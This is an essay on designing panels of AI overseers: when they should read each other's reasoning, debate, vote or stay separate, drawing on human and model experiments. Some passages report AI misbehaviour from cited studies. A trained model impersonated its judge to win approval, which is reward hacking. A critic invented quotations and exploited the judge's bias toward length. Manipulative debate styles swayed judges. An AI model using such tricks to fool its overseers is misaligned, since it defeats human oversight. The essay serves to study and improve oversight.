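Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. In a typical version, three people choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has four good qualities and candidate B has three. Each person knows all three of B's qualities but only two of A's, one that everyone knows and one that only they know. So each person starts out preferring B by three to two, although together they know enough to see that A is better by four to three.

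*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the method. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the better candidate. When the information was split among members, groups often failed to pool it, because their discussions tended to dwell on what everyone already knew.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose three people each independently mention any fact they know with a probability of 0.5. A fact that all three know then comes up 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), while a fact that only one person knows comes up 50% of the time. If three facts are each known to only one person, like those in the log, all three come up only 12.5% of the time. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three chose between two professors for a teaching award. They talked more about the information they all had, but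 only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Language models also have difficulty pooling information that is split among them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must choose where to take people in an emergency. West City lies across a bridge, East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and all four agents know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The agents must combine these facts to rule out both the bridge and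 the tunnel and choose the road to North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups that had to pool their information were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. On the three tasks that both people and models tried, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, still below the 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4.1 agents that started with all the facts.

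To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion rules on 18 of the tasks.

| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weighs the evidence and votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
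| Each agent states everything it knows in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

GPT-4.1 groups failed on 96% of these tasks when they discussed freely, but on only 7% when every agent had to disclose everything. Nearly all the failures must therefore have come from agents not sharing facts they held. Asking the agents to share everything helped much less than forcing them to. On the three tasks where Li and colleagues tried asking, accuracy rose only to 46.7%. Longer discussion didn't solve the problem either, since accuracy on those tasks was 23% after 15 rounds and 13% after 20.

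These failure rates don't apply to panels in general. Li and colleagues built every task so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, and they kept most of the tasks only after GPT-4.1 agents had failed them with partial information and solved them with full information. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. But larger models were not reliably better at pooling information, and *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a new method for such tasks, still describes existing methods as partial solutions.

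The three overseers of the log would clearly do better by pooling their information than by voting, so the third premise of the case for separation, that reading doesn't make up for what it destroys, fails here. However, the gain comes from the shared facts rather than from discussion, since groups that had disclosed everything did about as well as single agents working alone with all the information. The overseers could therefore give their verdicts separately and list their facts afterwards, which would delay the engineer only slightly.

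But a list that disclosed everything in a 10,000-page log would be as long as the log, so each overseer has to choose what to report without knowing what the others have seen. The overseers may therefore have to ask each other questions. Li and colleagues noticed that the best models pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for missing ones, while weaker models agreed on East Town before the relevant facts had been shared. If Wednesday's overseer asks what is in the folder, the overseers will find the fault, but a fixed form might never prompt that question.

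### When one person can prove it

Overseers that have read the same material can still help each other if one of them understands it better. The most encouraging evidence comes from people solving logic puzzles.

In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people miss the 7. Only 10% to 20% of people solve the standard puzzle alone. When Moshman and Geil (1998) had people discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% solved it.

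Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether people with the right answer persuade others by their arguments or just by being more confident. Students in Paris solved short problems, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The answer is 5 cents, not 10.) Each student then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one adopted it in 18 of 40 cases. None of the 35 right answers changed after a student read an argument for the wrong one.

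In another experiment with a harder puzzle, 39% of the people who were wrong changed their minds after reading a good argument, and the most confident were no less likely to do so than the rest. Trouche and colleagues then altered the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid. Only one of the 26 people who had solved the altered version was persuaded by the argument. So people were responding to the logic and not just to a convincing style.

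Face-to-face groups did better still. Students in Switzerland first tried the harder puzzle alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one person had solved the puzzle beforehand, and all 11 adopted that person's answer. In five of these groups, a single member persuaded colleagues who all agreed on the same wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues left out one group that rejected the standard answer because, reasonably, it considered a widow neither clearly married nor clearly unmarried. Many students could also solve a similar problem alone afterwards, so they had learned more than the answer.

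GPT-4o did far worse in Hao and colleagues' experiment, where it rarely reached the right answer if only one of the four answers it saw was correct. That experiment used different questions, and many of them probably had no short proof that would convince someone who had answered incorrectly.

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) found that the right answer to a counter-intuitive problem spread through large groups when members could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. On problems like these, a panel of overseers that shared only verdicts would take on most of the risks of communicating and get hardly any of the benefit.

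### When nobody can prove it

A lone member who is right can win over a group only if the others can check the argument for themselves and the member has the ability, motivation and time to present it. Even in mathematics, these conditions don't always hold. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when that partner was right, but so did 7 of 12 pairs when that partner was wrong. They also describe a study by Aramovich and Larson (2013) in which people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't sure of it.

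When no one can prove an answer, confidence has more influence. On questions about perception or general knowledge, weighting each member's answer by their confidence predicts what a group will decide after discussion. The grant reviewers also couldn't prove their judgments to each other, which may be why discussion brought them agreement but no clear improvement.

Overseers face both kinds of question. An overseer with a test showing that a dismissed employee can still log in should be able to convince any competent colleague. There may be no such test for whether an agent's odd behaviour was an accident or an attempt to hide something. Reading each other's reasoning helps most with the first kind of question, but waiting until everyone has recorded an answer also does the least harm there. The Swiss students all wrote down an answer before they spoke, and they still settled on the right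 one.

### Two debaters and a judge

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion works best when people have common incentives but disagree. Debate creates the disagreement deliberately. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

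The scheme depends on each debater answering the other. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes, an example that also works with small numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge can add, but has time to check only one of the 16 numbers.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half. She says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
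2. Bob, the other debater, disputes the count from 9 to 16. Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and there are two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob disputes the count from 13 to 16. Alice says that 13 to 14 contains one and 15 to 16 contains one.
4. Bob disputes the count from 15 to 16. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

With a million numbers, the same procedure takes about 20 steps. Bob can find the false half each time only because he has read Alice's figures. If they had written separate reports, one giving a total of seven and the other six, the judge would have had to check every number to choose between them.

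Irving and colleagues show that debate could, in theory, help a judge settle harder problems. A judge with limited computing time can settle problems in a class called NP by checking a finished solution. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class and includes finding the best moves in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. In practice, debaters don't play perfectly and judges make mistakes, so the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can test.

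"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then argued for different digits, one of them correct, by taking turns revealing pixels. With their help, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance and could adapt the lie during the game. Making debaters commit before they read each other therefore helped here too.

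### Does debate help the judge?

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results, partly because the judges had access to different information. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Debate helped weaker judges reach the truth more than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains or none. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, some of the early benefit probably came from bringing hidden evidence to the judge, which is itself a way of pooling evidence.

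Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden evidence. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The critic could choose its side, unlike in most debates. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. For three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher with the critic than under consultancy, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic made no clear difference for the other two.

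In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a critic can make a judge less careful as well as better informed.

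Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that overseers need a long exchange. The critic had read only the proposed solution, and every overseer already reads the work it is checking, so separate critics could have provided the same benefit without reading one another's reasoning.

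Replies may matter more when the judge is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematical problems. The model learned to write solutions and to criticise them, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In ordinary training, without a critic, the model soon learned to win the judge's approval without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. At 30% of the way through this training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic.

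With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without a critic it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the true answers, which designers usually don't have, reached 77.3%. Adding a reply to the critic did not help further with the normal judge, but it did help when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words.

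People also seem to benefit from some versions of debate, but not all. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which people who could question an AI system and read one argument for each of two answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could only question it. The AI system alone was right 75% of the time. The two arguments didn't respond to each other, and the system was an old one, GPT-3.5.

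A fuller test of debate had a better result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

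Results for AI judges depended on the model. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall might be due to chance.

### Debaters together, judges apart

In the login case, the objecting overseer might have dropped its doubt after reading two confident approvals. A debater assigned to object has no reason to do that, because conceding means losing. Kenton and colleagues found that early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In Qiu and Gill's experiment, by contrast, the pair had to continue until they agreed, and the critic dropped its objection to a real bug.

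Assigning sides may also bring out more evidence. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that human groups whose members argued for assigned options discussed more facts, both shared and unshared, than groups that talked freely. With language models, the effect of assigned dissent is unpredictable. On three HiddenBench tasks, telling one of four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also suggests that an assigned objector may argue less persuasively for an objection it doesn't believe, even when the objection is right.

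If a debater objects to every code change, the engineer can't tell from its objections which changes are risky. That warning has to come from the judges, which is possible if there are several and they decide separately. The debaters can then read each other's reasoning freely without removing the disagreement that the engineer needs to see.

Carro and colleagues tested almost exactly this arrangement. When they grouped people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote of their separate answers, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people's answers produced 65.3%, the highest figure in the study. Other groups read a debate, answered individually, and then discussed it. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so the discussion did not improve it.

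They then ran panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and planted false beliefs in one or two of the copies, which kept accuracy near 50%.

| How the three judges decided after the debate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate votes, weighted by confidence | 55.3% |
| Separate votes | 53.8% |
| Discussion, then individual answers | 50.0% |
| Discussion until they agreed | 44.0% |

Only the panels that had to agree did clearly worse than all the others. When judges could keep their own answers, 25.8% of those who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer during discussion, while 17.7% of those who were wrong and outnumbered corrected themselves.

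In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised the judges' average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Only 11.1% of the outnumbered judges who were right switched to the majority's answer, compared with 27.8% of those who were wrong. This is some of the best evidence in favour of letting AI judges talk to each other. But Carro and colleagues didn't test a vote among different models, so it is unclear how much of the gain could have come from counting the judges' separate answers without any discussion.

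### Persuasive errors and shared weaknesses

Debate gives both sides an equal chance to speak, but their style may influence the judge. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 68 debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side also used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, faulty logic or heavy emphasis on an early impression. The 369 participants hadn't read the stories, so they had to rely on the debaters.

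The manipulative styles moved judgements by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range about 3 to 14) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which styles worked. The 8.6-point figure is probably higher than an average attempt would achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. But training a debater to win would similarly favour methods that change verdicts.

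Using several judges can magnify the effect of a persuasive style. Suppose nine separate judges are each right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent except for a shared weakness for that style. When the style is absent, their majority is right 62% of the time. If the style lowers each judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 46.4%, the majority's accuracy drops by 21 points, to 41%, because the judges are now worse than chance. Irving and colleagues suggested using a majority of several randomly chosen judges to reduce the influence of their prior beliefs. That works for beliefs that differ from judge to judge, but not for a weakness that most of them share.

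AI judges have such weaknesses before any debate begins, as Kohli's did, and debaters can learn to exploit them in training. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. After Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was criticising, and the judge often accepted them as real.

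A judge that checked each quotation against the solution would catch that trick. Length was harder to deal with. Kenton and colleagues limited each criticism to 150 words, which kept the judge reliable but left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake.

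## Ways to limit what overseers read, and when

Besides using a word limit to control how much a judge has to read, a designer can control whose work each overseer reads, which parts of it, and when. Several arrangements lie between full separation and full access. Most are meant to keep a record of the panel's early disagreement while still sharing good observations with everyone.

### Recording a verdict before reading

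In the simplest arrangement, each overseer submits a verdict with its reasons, then reads the others' and may submit a revised version. The system keeps both versions. In the login case, the engineer would see that one overseer had objected and later withdrawn the objection, and could check why. This keeps all the benefits of separation and still lets the overseers correct one another. It requires a second round of computing and a short delay, and it achieves little if the engineer sees only the final versions.

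Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested the first half of this arrangement in *Voting or Consensus?*, using groups of three copies of Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, with each copy playing a different expert. Normally, one copy drafted an answer and the others responded, mostly by polishing the draft instead of offering their own ideas. When every copy had to write its own draft first, accuracy on a set of reasoning questions rose by 3.3 points on average, although the gain varied with how the group made its final decision.

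### Second readers of mammograms

The largest comparison of reading before a verdict with reading after it comes from breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two people examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Some programmes hide the first reader's decision from the second, a practice doctors call blinding. Later diagnoses show who was right.

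*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements among 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. Reading was blinded for 34% of the women. If the readers disagreed, the case went to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decided.

When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time without blinding and 69.8% of the time with it. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader did so 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some decisions to recall but no decisions not to. The copying did some harm, because cases that both readers recalled usually skipped arbitration, which might have stopped a false alarm.

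| Result after arbitration | Blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women in whom screening found cancer | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Centres recalled about two fewer women per thousand with blinding, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Blinding may not explain the whole difference, because first readers, who had nobody to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). Centres that use blinding may have better readers or different patients, or first readers may decide differently when they know a colleague will see their decision. However, recalls were also lower with blinding at the six centres that used both arrangements.

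A Dutch programme that recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall had a different result. It switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month. Cooper and colleagues report that it caught 83.1% of cancers with blinding and 75.5% without. Blinding also raised needless recalls from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. Copying a warning could not have affected these results, since one reader's recall was enough. The extra cancers missed without blinding were probably missed because second readers saw an all-clear and kept a doubt to themselves, which is the danger in the login case. It isn't clear why this happened in the Netherlands but not in England. Perhaps a reader is more willing to voice a doubt when someone else will check it.

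The Dutch researchers later asked a third reader to settle the earlier disagreements. With this step, the programme would have caught 76% of cancers with blinding and 72.7% without, so the advantage of blinding shrank from 7.6 points to 3.3. Blinding produced extra warnings, but the third reader dismissed many of the correct ones.

In Scottish breast screening, the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion but may choose to look at it. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 examinations and found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The records don't show which second readers looked. Pairs that agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers, but the study did not count cancers that appeared between screenings. Agreement also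 saved work, as a pair with an agreement score of 0.8 (1 is perfect) sent 36 fewer cases per thousand to arbitration than a pair with 0.4. The Scottish pattern suggests that AI overseers shouldn't be free to choose whether to read each other's reasoning, because those most inclined to defer may be the ones that choose to look.

### Sharing evidence without verdicts, or answers without discussion

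A designer can let overseers share their evidence but not their conclusions. The best support for this comes from the hidden-profile tasks, where groups of models rarely failed once every member had to state all its facts. The drawback is that when an overseer leaves evidence off its list, the others also miss any hint its verdict would have given them about that evidence.

Deleting the conclusion from an overseer's written reasoning has worked badly in two experiments. The essay judges tested by Song and colleagues made larger errors when they read each other's reasons with the scores hidden. When Kaesberg and colleagues let their models exchange reasoning but no final answers, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and the answers became more alike. Readers can usually infer a conclusion from the argument for it, so hiding the conclusion may remove little of the pressure to agree. A designer who wants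 to withhold verdicts should probably withhold the arguments too and pass on only findings, though neither experiment tested that.

In the Delphi method, long used in forecasting, experts first answer separately. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. The experts don't have to face a forceful colleague, but the rounds take time and the summary can leave out important details.

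Kaesberg and colleagues tried something similar with models that answered alone, saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, answered again without conversing, and finally voted. This procedure was 7.4 points more accurate than ordinary discussion. The comparison doesn't show that the later rounds helped, because a vote on the separate first answers might have done just as well. The students in Zurich followed a procedure much like Delphi, and it mainly reduced their disagreement. A panel that uses Delphi rounds should therefore keep the answers from the first round.

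### Hiding who said what

Overseers can also read one another's full reasoning without knowing whose it is. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with groups of five copies of the same model. Each copy read one other copy's response. Ordinary instructions tell a model which response is its own and which is another agent's. In the anonymous version, the two responses appeared in random order with neutral labels.

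Because the copies were identical, neither answer deserved more trust based on which copy gave it. A model that judged only the content should, on average, have chosen the other copy's answer about as often as its own. With the usual labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other copy's answer in 80% of disagreements about medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without the labels, the figures were 51% and 49%.

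Choi and colleagues model this as a sum of beliefs and weights. The rate of switching minus the rate of keeping is

((a₂ − a₁) + (w₂ − w₁)) / total

Here a₁ and a₂ are the model's existing beliefs in its own answer and the other copy's, and w₁ and w₂ are the extra weights it gives each answer because of its source. The total covers its updated belief in every possible answer. Removing the labels makes w₁ and w₂ equal, so the update depends only on the beliefs. The labels made models more deferential in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four tests, and more stubborn in the other two.

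Anonymity reduced harmful changes of answer more than helpful ones. In the Qwen example, the rate at which models gave up a right answer for a wrong one fell by 64%, while the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer fell by 15%. Most of the other combinations showed the same pattern, though not always so strongly.

The disadvantage of hiding names is that an overseer can't give more weight to a colleague with a better record. Choi and colleagues tested for this problem by telling one copy to act as a doctor. Hiding names reduced the other copies' conformity to the "doctor" by a third, the same reduction as for a copy acting as a general assistant. But the "doctor" was no more accurate than the assistant, so the test doesn't show what a panel loses when it can't recognise a real expert. Whoever combines the votes afterwards could still give more weight to those of the better overseers.

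Even when names are hidden, an overseer can see how many others disagree with it. The objecting overseer in the login case would still see two approvals. Different models may also recognise one another's style. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Semi-isolated groups

When dozens of overseers check a large system, a designer can divide them into groups that share everything internally but have few links to other groups. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, studied such groups in a version of Zollman's model with two options, which succeeded 50% and 49% of the time.

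The first simulations varied the number of links between members without dividing them into groups. In communities of up to eight, fewer links gave better results after 2,000 rounds, as Zollman had found. Communities of 12 or more did best with about 35% of all possible links, because in sparser ones the right answer had not spread to everyone by then. After 10,000 rounds, the best figure for these larger communities was closer to 20%.

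Communities with similar average accuracy could carry very different risks. In communities of 48, about 80% of members ended up right on average, both with the fewest possible links and with 78% of all possible links. In the sparse communities, a clear majority was right in almost every run, and some members disagreed. In the dense ones, everyone was right in about three quarters of the runs and everyone was wrong in the rest, so an engineer who consulted one would get a unanimous but wrong verdict about one time in four.

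Jonard and colleagues then split 96 members into tightly connected groups and redirected some of the links at random to connect different groups. Groups of 12 to 24 did best when about 10% of links had been redirected, and the first few outside links brought most of the benefit. The researchers warn that nobody fully understands when fewer links help, since experiments with people have given mixed results.

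A panel of three is too small to divide into groups, and these findings apply only to overseers that search for evidence. Groups can also separate for periods of time, as in the experiments with intermittent contact. Any separation also limits how much a faulty or manipulated overseer can affect the others.

### What each rule does with a lone objection

Preserving disagreement between overseers matters only if the rule for combining their verdicts uses it. On a panel of three, a single objection has no effect under majority voting, but it blocks the change if approval must be unanimous, and it triggers human review if disagreements go to a person.

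In breast cancer screening, a warning from only one reader can catch cancers that the other missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. A blinded second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Recalling women only when both readers agreed would have missed those 82 cancers, while acting on either reader's warning meant recalling an additional 530 women who did not have cancer.

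*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested unanimous voting on 492 database queries written by AI. Open-weight models judged each query separately, and a panel of one to six models accepted it only if every member called it correct. The researchers checked the queries by running them on ten databases. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries, and they accepted a little under 60% of the wrong ones. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries independently, all three would accept only 22%, so these judges probably shared many errors.

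Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries, but they also rejected more correct ones, which would then need human review. The choice of panel members affected the results at every size. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting, so they can't show how much safer unanimity is than a majority vote.

Requiring agreement may also help by making a panel more willing to withhold an answer, much as an overseer should withhold approval when it lacks evidence. Kaesberg and colleagues found that models scored 2.8 points higher on general-knowledge questions when they had to agree, but 13.2 points higher on reasoning questions when they voted. On one reading test, however, models that had to agree did better on questions that could not be answered from the text. The voting groups also talked for longer, so the decision rule may not explain the whole difference.

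Merging several models' work into one text is risky. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, had a team of different models complete 42 tasks and compared the result with a single model's answer. The team's win rate was 0.81 when AI judges selected its best answer, 0.50 when it took a majority vote and 0.18 when a model blended the answers. Independent judges gave much lower win rates but confirmed the direction of the findings. The tasks involved writing answers, not checking work, but a summary of three overseers' reports could lose a lone objection in the same way, so the engineer should be able to read the original reports.

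An AI system that settles disagreements may also be swayed by what it reads. Kaesberg and colleagues asked models to check a group's final answer, and the models challenged it less often when they also saw the discussion behind it. On one set of reasoning questions, the rate of challenges fell by 60%. But more challenges didn't lead to better answers, so showing only the answer isn't enough to make such a check useful.

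### A worked comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that three independent overseers each catch a fault with probability 0.6 and raise a false alarm about a sound change with probability 0.1. The probability that at least two object to a faulty change is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%. The probability that at least one objects is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. For sound changes, these probabilities are 2.8% and 27.1%.

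Now suppose the overseers discuss each change until they agree. A true objection raised by any of them survives the discussion with probability q, and a false one with probability r. The panel then catches 93.6% × q of the faults and wrongly flags 27.1% × r of the sound changes. It beats a majority vote on both counts only if q is above 0.648/0.936, or about 0.69, and r is below 0.028/0.271, or about 0.10.

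A majority vote already keeps 69% of true objections and 10% of false ones, because real faults are more likely to draw two objections. Discussion is better only if it separates true objections from false ones more accurately than the vote does.

Suppose it does, with a q of 0.8 and an r of 0.05. The panel then catches 74.9% of faults and raises false alarms on 1.4% of sound changes, so it does better than the majority on both measures. But 25% of faults reach the engineer without an objection, compared with 6.4% if the overseers report separately.

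Separate reports give the engineer more work. If 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, the engineer has to examine 338 changes to follow up every objection, compared with about 87 after the discussion. An engineer who wrongly dismisses a fifth of the true objections will also catch only 75% of the faults, no more than the discussion did. Referral is therefore worth the extra work only if the engineer judges objections better than the overseers would.

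These figures change if the overseers share errors. In the middle column below, the three overseers act as a single overseer on a random 40% of changes and independently on the rest. This gives a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.4 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: faults caught | 64.8% | 62.9% | 60% |
| Majority: false alarms | 2.8% | 5.7% | 10% |
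| Any objection: faults caught | 93.6% | 80.2% | 60% |
| Any objection: false alarms | 27.1% | 20.3% | 10% |
| To catch more faults than the majority, q must exceed | 0.69 | 0.78 | Impossible |
| To raise fewer false alarms, r must be below | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1 |

With perfect correlation, either all three overseers object or none does. Every voting rule gives the same result as a single overseer, so running the other two only adds expense. The overseers have no disagreement to settle through discussion. Discussion might still lead them to withdraw some false alarms, but it can't help them catch more faults.

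The calculation assumes that discussion can only keep or drop objections that someone has already raised. It leaves out faults like the exposed customer records, which none of the three overseers could have noticed before they compared what they knew.

### How often lone warnings survive discussion

Norway's breast screening programme allows a rough estimate of q and r for real experts. Two radiologists score each mammogram separately. If either gives more than the lowest possible score, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman, bringing in a third radiologist if they can't agree. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women through this process.

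In 35,818 cases, only one radiologist had raised a concern. The discussions led to recalls for 8,810 of these women, of whom 697 had cancer. Of the 27,008 who were not recalled, 97 were diagnosed with cancer before the next screening, and that screening found another 243 cancers.

The discussions kept 88% of the true lone warnings if only the 97 cancers were already visible, and 67% if the 243 were visible too. They kept about 23% of the false ones. Requiring both radiologists to raise a concern would have lost all the true lone warnings. These rates can't be compared directly with the thresholds in the worked example, which apply to three overseers and include objections that several of them raised.

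Women whose cases were dismissed in discussion still had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer diagnosis before the next screening, compared with women about whom neither radiologist had raised a concern. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest adapting women's follow-up to this risk. A panel of overseers could similarly keep withdrawn objections attached to a code change, so that engineers can recheck those changes first when they have time.
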